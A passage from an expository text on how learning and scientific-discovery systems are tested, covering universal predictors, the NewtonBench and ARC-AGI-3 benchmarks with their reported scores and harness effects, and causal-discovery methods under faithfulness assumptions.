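Jordi Grau-Moya, Tim Genewein and colleagues (2024) used a much wider class of worlds in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They generated random programs in a simple programming language, ran each one for a limited time, and trained networks to predict the next symbol of the output. With unlimited programs and perfect training, the networks would make the same predictions as Solomonoff's mixture. They also included simpler sources, such as sequences in which the next bit's probabilities depend on a few earlier bits, because the best possible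 predictor for these is known.

Larger networks generally predicted better. Some of what they learned from random programs also carried over to the simpler sources, which suggests that they had picked up broadly useful patterns.

No network trained this way can be a fully universal predictor, because Putnam's argument applies to every computable predictor. The time limit also excludes sequences that take a long time to compute.

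Sterkenburg lists this paper among several recent attempts to use Solomonoff induction to understand deep learning. His doubts about the ideal apply here too, because the choice of programming language determines which outputs are common and so acts as the prior. As with TabPFN, we have to test the network on sequences that people care about to learn whether the choice was good, because the theory's universality doesn't show that it was.

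### Worlds with unfamiliar rules

Language models are trained on text that includes Newton's law of gravity, so asking one to rediscover it may only test its memory. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by altering known laws, for example by changing how a force depends on distance. It has 324 tasks from twelve areas of physics. In each task, the model chooses experiments, receives measurements from a simulation, and must state the altered law.

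The models tested in 2025 could often find the law in simple systems, but they did much worse in complicated ones or when the measurements contained a little noise. The ability to run code sometimes hurt the stronger models, because they settled too soon on a formula that fitted fairly well. Newer models may do better, so these results are most useful as a list of difficulties to test for.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best AI score on a set of unpublished games was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July, the foundation measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5.

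In September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that passes information between the game and the model. It reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair one for comparing models, but someone who wants to know what the complete system can do may reasonably prefer the higher one. The seeker under test is the model together with its harness, and a result for one combination doesn't apply to another.

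The two benchmarks also use different belief relations. NewtonBench scores the law that the model states, while ARC-AGI-3 scores how the model plays. A player could win a game with a partly false idea of its rules, as long as the false part never affected a move. A model can't memorise solutions to the unpublished games, but a developer could still train it on thousands of similar ones. A high score would then be weaker evidence of how well the model copes with unfamiliar rules.

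### How trials and theorems help each other

For a small class of worlds, trials can amount to a proof. There are only 5,832 diagrams for the three-state box, so a designer can run a deterministic seeker in every one. By Moore's argument, if the announced diagram behaves differently from the true one, the difference appears in some sequence of at most four presses. There are sixteen sequences of four presses, so a computer can check every announced diagram against the true one with 5,832 × 16 = 93,312 short runs. If it finds no difference, the seeker is reliable throughout the class. A designer needs sampling only when the class is too large to test every world.

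In larger classes, a surprising success can suggest a theorem. FLOP's designers presented it for linear effects and normally distributed noise, but it did about as well in their experiments with other noise distributions. Kugler and colleagues suggest that because FLOP uses only correlations, it may need only what they call covariance-faithfulness, the assumption that a correlation or partial correlation is zero exactly when the diagram implies it. Under this assumption, the correlations identify the group of diagrams that imply the same independencies as the true diagram, whether or not the effects are linear.

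Kugler and colleagues also show that neither covariance-faithfulness nor ordinary faithfulness implies the other. Suppose that B equals A plus noise, and C equals 2A − B plus noise, where A and both noise terms are independent and have variance 1. Then B directly affects C, but their correlation is zero because this effect cancels the association due to their common cause, A. If the noise is not normally distributed, B and C are still dependent, so ordinary faithfulness holds and covariance-faithfulness fails. This world is worth including when testing a method that relies on correlations.

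Trials can also reveal an unstated assumption. For example, rescaling the data showed that NOTEARS depended on the units. Ferdous and Gani found a similar limit in DYNOTEARS, which assumes linear effects but scored 0.99 in their standard non-linear worlds. They suspected that it did well because the non-linear step in those worlds never reverses the order of two values. When they replaced this step with a sine function, which reverses the order of some values, the score fell to 0.88.

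Theorems in turn help identify worlds that random draws are likely to miss. Strengths drawn at random almost never cancel exactly, so the usual simulator rarely produces a system like a thermostat, in which effects cancel. The theorems on faithfulness give a tester reason to build such worlds on purpose, and to try near-cancellations at several sample sizes. In the earlier example of exercise and weight, a standard test needed about five million observations to detect the effect, so a designer whose method misses it with 1,000 could waste time looking for a bug that isn't there.
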